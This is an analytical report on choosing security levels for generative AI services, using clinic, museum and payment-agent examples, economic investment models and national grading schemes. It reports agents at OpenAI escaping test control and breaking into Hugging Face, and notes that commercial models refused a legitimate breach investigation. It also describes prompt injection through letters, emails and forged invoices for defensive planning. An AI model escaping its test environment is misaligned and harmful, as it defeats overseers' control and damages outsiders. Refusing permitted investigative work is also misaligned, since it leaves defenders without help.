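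A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how likely most compromises are. Even a perfect test score doesn't establish the probability that a system will resist an attacker who adapts. But a deployer can often decide without a precise estimate. Suppose limiting the clinic's assistant to the patient whose record is open would cost $20,000 a year in programming and lost convenience, and a breach of the whole retrieval store would do $2 million of harm. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of such a breach by at least one percentage point, so the clinic doesn't need to know whether that chance is 5% or 15% to begin with.

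Harm is also usually easier to estimate than likelihood. The clinic, for example, can count the records its assistant can open. This is a good reason to start from harm when setting the level of protection. The approach is less helpful if experts disagree about whether a measure achieves even that one percentage point, or if the loss would be so large that no organisation could survive it. In those cases the deployer should first look for ways to reduce the possible loss.

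The argument also leaves open whose harm counts. A clinic that prioritizes preventing the most harm to itself may be following the principle as its managers understand it, while neglecting its patients. The definition of harm potential includes harm to everyone, but that doesn't give the clinic a reason to pay for other people's safety.

### What a service's benefits can justify

"Commensurate with the benefits" can mean several different things. Suppose the clinic's assistant saves staff time worth $500,000 a year and sometimes finds an allergy that a hurried doctor would have missed.

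Benefits can justify accepting residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. After the clinic restricts the assistant's access and removes names from prompts, an intruder at the inference host could still read medical details as they pass through. The clinic cannot eliminate this risk without giving up the rented model. It can reasonably accept the risk if patients gain more from better-informed care than they stand to lose.

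The clinic needs evidence for such a judgement. The Canadian commissioners want organisations to show that a tool is necessary and likely to be effective, not merely that it might be useful. They also recommend a separate review of privacy and ethics, with independent oversight, when information is sensitive and consent may be inadequate, as in health care. This is sensible because the tool saves staff time, while patients bear the risk that their medical histories could leak.

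A valuable service may also deserve more protection, because losing it would do more harm. Once doctors rely on the assistant, an outage at a busy hour could delay treatment, and a tampered summary could mislead someone who has stopped checking the original notes. The clinic should therefore have a second way to search the records, and should test whether clinicians still notice errors in drafts. This argument supports stronger protection of availability and integrity, but it has little to do with confidentiality, since a stolen medical history does the same damage however much time the assistant saves.

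An AI service's benefits do not excuse weaker protection. Suppose that limiting the assistant to one patient's record lowers the yearly chance of a $2 million breach by three percentage points, and so prevents $60,000 of harm a year on average. The clinic should compare that $60,000 with the $20,000 that the restriction costs, not with the assistant's $500,000 of benefits, because it would keep almost all of those benefits with the restriction in place.

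Lost usefulness counts against a safeguard that causes it. If a filter for injected instructions blocked so many harmless letters that the assistant lost half its value, the filter would cost the clinic $250,000 a year. The clinic could reasonably reject the filter unless it prevented at least as much harm, but would then still have to look for another way to protect patients from hostile letters.

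Requiring a minimum level of protection, however great the benefits of a service, could do harm in an emergency. If a flood had destroyed the clinic's usual systems, a poorly protected assistant might be better than none, and a rule against using it could lead to deaths. A minimum designed for clinics would also burden museums needlessly.

But the people who argue for an exception usually estimate the benefits themselves, while other people often bear the risk. Patients cannot inspect the clinic's server, and few know which companies receive their notes. A low minimum therefore seems right, with the cheap measures for every service and reliable access control for any service that holds other people's sensitive information. An emergency exception should have an end date and a named person responsible for it.

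### How much protection is worth buying

These comparisons help with individual safeguards but do not give the clinic a budget. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, developed a widely used model of how much an organisation should spend in total. Their model has four main quantities:

- *L* is the potential loss, which they calculate by multiplying the loss from a breach by the probability that someone attempts one.
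- *v* is the vulnerability, the probability that an attempt succeeds if the organisation spends nothing more on security.
- *z* is the additional spending on security.
- *S* is the probability that an attempt succeeds after that spending.

The organisation wants to maximise the expected loss it avoids, minus what it spends:

(*v* − *S*) × *L* − *z*

The answer depends on how quickly spending reduces *S*. One of Gordon and Loeb's formulas, in its simplest form, is

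*S* = *v* / (α*z* + 1)

where α measures how effective each dollar is. Suppose the clinic's vulnerability is 0.5 and α is 0.00001 per dollar. The first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, from 50% to 25%. Halving it again takes another $200,000, so each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

The clinic should keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. By calculus, this happens when

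*v*α*L* / (α*z* + 1)² = 1, so *z* = (√(*v*α*L*) − 1) / α

Suppose an attempt is certain and a breach would cost the clinic $1 million, so *L* is $1 million. Then *v*α*L* is 5, its square root is about 2.236, and the best amount to spend is $123,607. Spending that much lowers the chance of a breach to 22.4%. If the clinic spent $200,000 instead, the additional $76,000 or so would prevent only about $57,000 of expected loss.

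The result, about $124,000, is roughly a quarter of the $500,000 the clinic could expect to lose if it spent nothing. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two families of formulas, including this one, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of that expected loss. For the simple formula above, the limit is 25%.

Managers might be tempted to use 37% as a general ceiling for security budgets, but the proof covers only those two families. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the bound holds for every formula that meets their basic conditions, which are that:

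- information that is already perfectly safe stays safe;
- spending nothing changes nothing;
- each additional dollar reduces the danger, but by less than the one before; and
- enough spending can bring the danger as close to zero as the organisation likes.

Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed formulas that meet all the model's conditions and for which the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical requirement about smoothness, it approached 100%. Spending nearly the whole expected loss makes sense if each dollar prevents slightly more than a dollar of that loss until the danger is almost gone.

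For both families, Gordon and Loeb also assume that new security spending has no fixed costs. They justify this by supposing that the organisation already has some protection, such as access controls and staff who spend part of their time on security. For services with little to lose, the best additional amount can be zero, as it is with the clinic's values for *v* and α whenever *L* is $200,000 or less. The museum could reasonably conclude from such a result that its guide needs no additional protection, but not that it needs no protection at all.

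Other assumptions limit how useful the model is to a deployer. It covers a single threat and an organisation that cares only about average losses, and Gordon and Loeb did not intend it for catastrophic ones. It also treats the likelihood of an attempt as fixed. Attacks often come in bursts, as when thieves share a stolen key, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to cover such bursts. Attackers also choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs and gains, and finds that the original model often recommends too little spending. In the new model, a defender may be justified in spending as much as the entire potential loss.

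The values for *v* and α are the weakest part of any such calculation. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to determine how likely a threat is or how vulnerable an organisation is. Willemson notes that nobody has shown that Gordon and Loeb's formulas describe real security measures. The $124,000 figure is useful for comparing cases, but the clinic should not put it in a budget.

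The model also leaves out one of the best options for a generative AI service, which is to reduce the loss from a successful attack. In the model, spending can reduce only the chance that an attack succeeds. The clinic can reduce the loss itself by limiting what the assistant can open. If this lowered *L* from $1 million to $300,000, the best amount to spend on preventing breaches would fall to about $22,000, and the clinic's total expected cost, including remaining losses, would fall from about $347,000 to $145,000. The restriction would therefore be worth up to $202,000.

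Limiting the loss is especially attractive when attacks are very hard to stop. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas, highly vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and the same α, additional spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. If a determined attacker can nearly always get past an agent's filters, adding another may be a waste of money, but removing one of the agent's tools still limits the loss.

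### When other people bear most of the loss

The clinic's loss of $1 million might consist of fines, legal fees and patients who go elsewhere. But patients would suffer too. Some might lose jobs or relationships if their diagnoses became public, and criminals could blackmail others. If we value this harm at $9 million, the total is $10 million, and the same formula gives a best amount of $607,107.

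| | Counting only the clinic's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Potential loss | $1 million | $10 million |
| Best amount to spend | $123,607 | $607,107 |
| Chance of a breach afterwards | 22.4% | 7.1% |
| Remaining expected harm to everyone | $2,236,068 | $707,107 |

Ten times as much harm justifies only about five times as much spending, because each additional dollar buys less protection. Safeguards can therefore be commensurate with harm without increasing in direct proportion to it.

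Going from the lower amount to the higher one would cost the clinic $483,500 and prevent about $1.53 million of expected harm, which is a good bargain for society. But only about $153,000 of that harm would be the clinic's own loss. A clinic that considers only its own finances will stop at $124,000, even if it understands the danger perfectly. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (US Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) likewise argues that a business may rationally invest less in security than would be best for society, because cyberattacks also harm outsiders.

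Competition is unlikely to solve this problem, because patients cannot see how well a clinic protects its server and so cannot choose the safest one. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada study, models companies whose clients cannot observe their security. The companies invest too little, even though they can try to attract clients by signaling their investment. In the model, a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of investment or by making companies bear more of their clients' losses.

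Liability is meant to make the clinic bear the losses. If it had to compensate every patient in full, its potential loss would be $10 million, and it would choose to spend $607,000 without anyone telling it how. This solution is attractive because a clinic usually knows better than a judge or regulator which measures would work on its own systems.

Victims often cannot prove where a leak came from. If they recovered only a third of their $9 million, the clinic's potential loss would be $4 million, and it would do best to spend about $347,000 on safeguards. A small clinic may also be unable to pay. If losing $2 million would bankrupt it, it has no financial reason to consider harm beyond that and would spend about $216,000.

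Regulation can work where liability fails, because an inspector can act before a breach and does not have to trace one. But a regulator does not know how strict the standard should be for each clinic, so a single standard will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. The two work best together, when the law sets a minimum for everyone and liability encourages organisations with more at stake to go further.

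### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. It also argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

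OpenAI's position resembles the clinic's in the model. OpenAI pays to isolate and monitor its tests, while other organisations bear much of the harm if an agent escapes. California's suit would use both remedies in the Bank of Canada study. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, which would work like a minimum standard for one company. It also wants civil penalties, repayment of improperly obtained money and surrender of any profits from the violations, which would make weak protection more expensive for OpenAI.

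The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly affect the safety budget of a company OpenAI's size. If it counted each person reached by a false statement about safety, as California courts have sometimes done in deception cases, the total could be in the billions.

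The case also shows how little outsiders know about such incidents. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's allegation that the company refused to provide detailed information about all of them. Many of the incidents may have been harmless, but customers and other companies cannot judge OpenAI's precautions if they know about only a third of them.

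OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson said that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other labs have the same problem, that is a good argument for a rule that binds all of them, since a judgment against OpenAI alone would raise only its costs. But the problem being common does not show that OpenAI's own precautions were adequate.

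Part of the dispute concerns whether benefits can excuse weaker protection. The attorney general's office alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and tests its models. This can be reasonable, because a test of how much damage a model could do may be worthless if the model refuses to try. But removing a model's restrictions increases the harm it could do, so its environment has to be more secure. The value of the test could justify accepting the risk that remains after strong isolation and monitoring are in place, but it could not justify omitting those protections.

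No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Even if California wins, the case would not settle what a deployer owes to others when an outsider takes over its service, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

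## Choosing the level of protection for a particular service

A deployer decides how much protection a service needs by rating how much harm a compromise could do, then using that rating to choose controls, the individual safeguards the service must have. Governments and companies have published several methods for this, but most predate generative AI or grade only one source of harm, so a deployer usually has to add some questions of its own.

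### From a harm rating to a list of controls

The US government's method begins with NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). A federal agency lists the types of information a system holds. For each type, it rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do.

| Rating | Overall effect | Harm to individuals |
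|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |

The system takes the highest confidentiality rating of any information it holds, and does the same for integrity and availability. One of NIST's examples is a system that controls the electricity supply of a military base. Its sensor readings are not secret, but false or missing readings could do severe harm. Its administrative records rate low for all three. The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak of details about the system itself could also do damage.

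A companion standard, FIPS 200, assigns a system the highest of its three ratings, so the electricity system is high-impact. The agency then uses NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which has one baseline, or starting list of security controls, for each level. The *Baseline coverage heat map* from cyber.trackr.live lists 149 controls for low-impact systems, 287 for moderate and 370 for high. The controls on access alone increase from 11 at the low level to 39 at moderate. The totals are a poor measure of strength because a written policy and a redesigned network can each count as one control.

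Taking the highest rating is cautious, but it can be wasteful. If a system holds a thousand public documents and one sensitive file, that file determines the level of protection for the whole system. The agency can often save money by moving that file to a separate system.

### What the ratings miss

FIPS 199 rates information, and a generative AI service can do harm in ways that depend on more than the information it holds.

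The biggest gap in the ratings is that they don't account for a service's power to act. NIST acknowledged in a footnote that running programs need protection too, but left them out "in the interest of simplification", assuming that the information ratings would cover the worst case. That assumption holds for the electricity system, where false readings would do about as much harm as false commands, but not for the payment agent. Suppose one version of the agent prepares a list of payments for an employee to send, and another sends them itself. Both get the same ratings because they hold the same invoices and bank details, but only the second could empty the company's account overnight.

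The ratings also don't account for who can supply text that the model reads. NIST leaves threats and vulnerabilities to a separate risk assessment, which an agency may neglect once it has its list of controls. Suppose the clinic had a second assistant that searched only notes written by its own staff. A compromise of either assistant would be equally bad, but a stranger could attack the existing one by sending the clinic a letter. The existing assistant therefore needs tighter limits on what an injected instruction could do.

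Finally, the definitions grade how badly a person suffers, but not how many people do. A leak of one patient's history and a leak of 40,000 patients' histories could both count as significant harm to individuals. An agency may rate the larger leak higher, but the definitions do not specify when it should. The number affected matters more for generative AI because every user depends on the same model, system prompt and retrieval store. A fraudster who deceives one accounts clerk may get one payment, but a fraudster who finds wording that deceives the payment agent could use it on all 200 invoices the agent handles in a day.

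A deployer can fill these gaps by asking three more questions:

- What could the service do without a person's approval, and could anyone undo it?
- Who can put text in front of the model?
- How many people or payments could one compromise affect before somebody stopped it?

For the payment agent, the last question can be answered in dollars. If nothing limits the agent's payments, an attack that goes unnoticed over a weekend could cost the company its whole balance. If the bank refuses to pay out more than $500,000 a day, the weekend loss is at most $1 million. A weekend limit of zero would prevent any loss, and suppliers can probably wait until Monday to be paid.

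A safeguard should affect the rating only if it would still work when the model does everything the attacker wants. The bank's limit passes this test, but a filter for injected instructions does not, because it gives no protection once an attacker gets past it. Without this rule, a deployer could install a filter, declare the service low-risk and use that rating to justify omitting the other controls.

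### How other schemes set the level

Block, a payments company, grades its generative AI projects by the sensitivity of their data. *GenAI Security Principles* places public and ordinary internal data in a baseline tier, personal information and transaction histories in a middle tier, and full card numbers, Social Security numbers and tax returns in a top tier. Eleven principles are required or recommended depending on the tier, and each higher tier includes the guidelines of the one below. Block introduced the principles after several hundred requests to approve AI projects made manual review unworkable. Development teams can use them as a checklist while designing a product.

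The drawback of this simplicity is that an agent's powers do not affect its tier. An agent that could rewrite the museum's whole website would stay in the baseline tier if it used only public data. Some of the principles partly make up for this, such as those saying that a model should have no more permissions than the person using it and that people should make the final decision when the impact is high. Block also treats a model's output as just as sensitive as its input, so a summary of a tax return needs the same protection as the return. Many deployers overlook this when they store answers.

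The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary set of 13 principles with no tiers. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The European standards body ETSI has the same 13 principles in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The UK code lets deployers choose controls based on factors including cost and their own tolerance for risk. This suits organisations of very different sizes, but a clinic willing to accept a high risk of loss to its patients could follow the code and still protect them badly.

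The *Security Recommendations for a Generative AI System* (2024) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, come closer to covering what FIPS 199 misses. Some of the 35 recommendations depend on the service. For instance, a deployer that uses a public cloud should choose one that meets ANSSI's security standard if the data are sensitive, the effect on the business is critical or the users are not trusted. ANSSI also recommends that no AI system carry out critical actions automatically, such as bank transactions, and that deployers limit or prohibit automatic actions when a system handles uncontrolled input such as emails. The payment agent, as the company first set it up, goes against both of these recommendations.

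ANSSI's guide is stricter than the museum needs. It recommends that services open to the public identify their users and check every answer before sending it. This would be reasonable for a bank's chatbot, but visitors who want to know when the museum closes should not have to create an account. Limits on tokens and spending would deal with most of the danger. The guide is incomplete for the clinic because it leaves the protection of personal data to other authorities.

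NIST is working on more detailed guidance called overlays, which adapt the existing controls to a particular kind of system. In an outline for an overlay on predictive AI, NIST (2026) applies the control on least privilege to models and data pipelines as well as to people. It planned to publish separate overlays for generative AI and agents, and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed generative AI as a proposed use case, with no draft overlay. The project has a new name because an executive order directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and it is still not limited to very advanced systems.

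The overlays may not help a deployer choose a level, even when they are ready. In the outline, NIST assumes that every system is moderate-impact and already has the moderate controls. The museum would begin with far more protection than it needs, and the clinic with too little. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and lets organisations adopt as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

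*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. At the lowest level, a company can probably keep its model weights from amateurs. The second level adds protection against professional hackers looking for easy targets, the third against criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, the fourth against the routine operations of leading state agencies, and the fifth against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

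A deployer that rents its model has no weights to protect, but it can still ask which attackers it expects to stop. The clinic should be able to stop ordinary criminals and detect a dishonest employee. It is unlikely to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, so if one of its patients is a government minister, it might do better to keep that patient's notes out of the assistant.

| Scheme | What sets the level | Number of levels | What changes between levels |
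|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 and NIST's baselines | Harm from losing confidentiality, integrity or availability | Three | The list of controls |
| Block | Sensitivity of the data | Three | Which principles are required or recommended |
| UK code and ETSI | Nothing; one baseline for all | One | The deployer decides how far to go |
| ANSSI | Sensitive data, critical impact, untrusted users or input | No fixed levels | Hosting, human approval and limits on automatic actions |
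| NIST's planned overlays | Type of AI system | One (moderate) | Controls for that type of system |
| RAND | Capability of the attacker | Five | Strength of protection for model weights |

### What a numerical score can hide

Some methods give each attack a numerical score. In DREAD, for example, an assessor rates an attack from 0 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the five ratings.

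In *Securing Educational LLMs*, Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) used DREAD to score 50 attacks on language models in schools and universities. They rated four as critical, 32 as high, 14 as medium and none as low. The critical attacks, which include direct prompt injection, all mislead a model through its input, and each scored 9. The researchers acknowledge that the scores are their own subjective judgements and that other experts would probably choose different ones.

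Small disagreements between experts could change an attack's rating. The team scored each category in steps of 2.5, so moving one category by one step changes the average by 0.5. Any of the four critical attacks would drop to high if another expert scored it one step lower in a single category. Ten other attacks scored 8.5, and any of them would become critical if one category were scored a step higher. The labels are also of little use to a university deciding what to do first, because 36 of the 50 attacks are rated high or critical.

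A more serious problem is that averaging can rank an easy attack that does little harm above a much more damaging one, because three of the five categories measure how easy an attack is and only two measure how much harm it does. Attribute inference, in which an attacker deduces personal characteristics from a model, received 2.5 for damage and 10 for everything else, an average of 8.5. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's systems until it pays, received 10 each for damage and affected users and 5 for everything else, an average of 7. Yet most universities would rather have someone guess at non-sensitive data than lose all their teaching systems.

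Zahid and colleagues add that criminals can hire ready-made ransomware, which makes an attack easier to reproduce. They calculate that raising reproducibility to 10 would bring the score to 9.5 and make ransomware critical. By their own method, however, the new average is

(10 + 10 + 5 + 10 + 5) / 5 = 8

which is still only high. Hired ransomware also requires less skill, so exploitability should arguably rise to 10 as well. The average would then be 9, which is critical after all.

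DREAD is still useful for making assessors state their reasons, and for comparing attacks on the same service that would do similar harm. A deployer should assess harm and ease of attack separately, using harm to set the level of protection and ease to decide which weakness to fix first. Several people should score the service independently before they discuss it. If their ratings differ, one of them may know something the others do not.

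### The three example services graded

The museum's guide rates low on all three FIPS 199 measures. NIST rates integrity and availability as moderate in its example of public information on a web server, but a visitor who gets a wrong answer about a painting loses very little.

The clinic's assistant rates high for integrity, because a summary that omits an allergy could kill a patient. NIST's wording suggests a moderate rating for confidentiality, since a leak rarely threatens anyone's life. But the assistant could expose thousands of patients' records at once, so the clinic should raise that rating to high. Availability can stay at moderate as long as doctors have another way to search the records.

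The payment agent's information would rate moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability. But the company should grade the agent high because it can send money without approval and reads text from strangers.

In the table, "credible" harm means the harm an attacker could do with the service's current access, before the deployer adds the listed controls.

| | Museum guide | Clinic assistant | Payment agent as first set up |
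|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Low | High | High |
| Worst credible harm | A day of false or offensive answers, a large bill or an outage | A patient dies after a false summary, or thousands of medical histories leak | The company loses its whole bank balance |
| Main passive threat | A supplier reads visitors' questions | A supplier, or an intruder there, copies patients' notes | Someone reads leaked logs and learns how to forge an invoice |
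| Main active attack | A flood of long prompts | Hostile instructions in a letter | A forged invoice |
| Required controls | Limits on tokens and spending; a separate server; a backup of the exhibition texts; padding if answers are streamed | Access only to the open patient's record; fewer details in prompts; few suppliers, with strict contracts; separate caches; no outside links or images in answers; alarms that reach staff at night; a clinician's check of each draft | Account numbers only from the accounting system; a phone call before any change to them; a daily limit at the bank; connections only to necessary systems; short-lived keys; few logs |
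| Residual risk | An embarrassing answer, or an afternoon without the guide | An intruder at the host reads some notes, or a clinician misses a false statement | A genuine supplier overcharges, or prices leak |
| Who accepts it | The manager responsible for visitor services | The clinic's directors, after an independent review on patients' behalf | The finance director |

With these controls in place, the company could regrade its agent as moderate. A forged invoice could then trigger a payment only to an account staff had already confirmed, and the bank's limit would apply even if the model followed every instruction in the invoice. The clinic's assistant should stay at high. Restricting it to one record greatly reduces the number of patients a hostile letter could affect, but a false summary of that record could still be fatal.

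The person who accepts the residual risk should have to answer for any loss and have the authority to switch the service off. The team that built the service is a poor choice because it wants the service to launch. In the clinic, someone without a stake in the assistant should also review the directors' decision, because patients bear most of the risk. The acceptance should be in writing and have an expiry date. The UK government warns that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk even with controls in place, so a written acceptance that lists no residual risk is probably wrong.

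### The museum guide with access to email

Suppose the museum lets visitors connect their email accounts so that its guide can find their tickets and send directions to their friends. The guide can then read and send visitors' messages. This changes the rating completely, even though the model, the exhibition texts and the museum's own data stay the same.

A mailbox may contain medical results, tax documents and links for resetting the passwords to other accounts. Anyone who knows a visitor's address can get text to the model by sending an email. The guide can then send the mailbox's contents to a stranger. It therefore has all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two warns against combining.

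The museum should now grade the guide as high. The worst credible harm is that an intruder takes over every connected email account and, through those, the visitors' other accounts. The main passive threat is a supplier that reads private messages, and the main active attack is a hostile email. The people at risk include the visitors' correspondents, who never agreed to the guide's use. Block's scheme would also put the guide in its top tier, because some mailboxes contain tax returns. Removing the guide's power to send messages would not lower its tier, because it could still read them.

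The museum would need most of the clinic's controls, which is hard to justify for a service that finds tickets. It could reduce the danger by deleting its stored access keys to visitors' mailboxes at closing time each day. If 3,000 visitors a year connect an account, about eight do so each day, so an intruder who copied the keys once would get into about eight mailboxes. If the museum had kept every key for a year, the intruder would get into up to 3,000.

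It would be even better if the museum gave the guide no access to the mailboxes. Visitors could get nearly the same benefit by scanning the code on their ticket and forwarding the directions that the guide displays. The museum would have to check the rating again because the guide would have access to ticket data. If a ticket code reveals only a date and an entry time, the rating can stay low.

### When to grade again

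The email connection shows how a small change to a product can alter its rating. In the UK code, the UK government calls for new threat modelling whenever someone adds or updates a setting. A full assessment each time would soon exhaust a small organisation, but somebody can ask the three additional questions in a few minutes. The deployer should then grade the service again if:

- the service gets a new tool or permission, or its answers can load content from outside;
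- the model reads text from a new source;
- the service gains access to more sensitive data or many more people's data;
- the deployer removes a human check, or staff begin to approve everything without looking;
- the deployer changes its model, gateway or inference host; or
- people come to depend on the service and abandon the older way of doing the work.

The deployer should grade the service again when the model changes, even if the tools stay the same. A more capable model may be able to find a flaw in the server it runs on, whereas its predecessor could only answer questions. The deployer should also grade the service again after an incident, including one at another organisation that uses the same supplier or software.

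Some changes happen without any decision by the deployer, as when a default setting let old Google keys use Gemini. ANSSI recommends reviewing the access rights of AI tools regularly, for example every month, in case an update has changed them. A yearly review could be enough for the museum's guide, but the clinic and the company should check permissions monthly. Deployers should also be able to lower a service's rating. If the company stops its agent from making payments, it can drop some of the controls and spend the money elsewhere.

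### When the safeguard is to restrict or withhold a service

When no available control reduces the possible harm enough, the remaining safeguard is to offer the service to fewer people, offer a weaker version or not offer it at all. For most deployers this means leaving out a tool, as the museum did with email. Model providers face the same choice on a much larger scale, because a capable model could help criminals attack organisations that have never used it.

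Anthropic has tried several forms of restriction in 2026. In April, it limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Those organisations were to use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

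The main argument for restricting access is that far fewer harmful requests get past a filter when few people are trying. If criminals send a generally available model 10,000 requests for help with break-ins and its filter misses 1% of them, about 100 succeed. If the provider gives access only to organisations it has checked, and just ten such requests arrive, the same filter would probably stop them all. The provider can also monitor a few dozen customers far more closely than millions.

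Restricting access also gives defenders time. If they can use the model first, they may repair flaws before criminals have a comparable tool. Restriction is also easier to reverse than release, since a company can widen access later but cannot undo a break-in that its model made possible.

The value of these benefits depends on how dangerous the model is and how soon others catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much the model helped to find them. If the trend continues, other companies' models should reach the same ability within a year. A restriction can therefore provide months of extra time, which is enough to repair many important programs but not to replace every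 old system in a hospital.

One objection to restricting a model to selected organisations is that it leaves out others that may face the same attackers. A small clinic is less likely to be selected than a large software company. Without access, the clinic benefits indirectly when its suppliers repair their products, but it cannot use the model to examine its own systems. The provider also decides who gets an advantage over competitors. Outsiders have little means of checking its reasons, and calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is.

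Safeguards like those on Fable 5 avoid some of this by letting everyone use the model for most purposes. But requests from attackers and defenders can look alike, which is why commercial models refused to help Hugging Face investigate its break-in. Sending such a request to a weaker model is better than refusing it, but that may be when an investigator most needs the stronger model. Providers could reduce the problem by checking security teams' identities in advance and giving them fuller access.

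Withholding a model from customers also does not reduce the risk from the provider's own use of it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test inside OpenAI. Amodei announced an experiment that partly addresses this danger, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities. A provider that considers a model too dangerous to sell should protect the model's weights and test environments accordingly.

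On balance, a temporary restriction is justified when the possible harm is severe, would fall mainly on outsiders and could not be undone, and when no tested safeguard is strong enough. Project Glasswing also put the delay to good use. The November pause is harder to judge because its value depends on how much the filters must improve and who decides that they are good enough. People outside the company could assess it more easily if Anthropic published a test that the filters must pass and let independent attackers carry it out.
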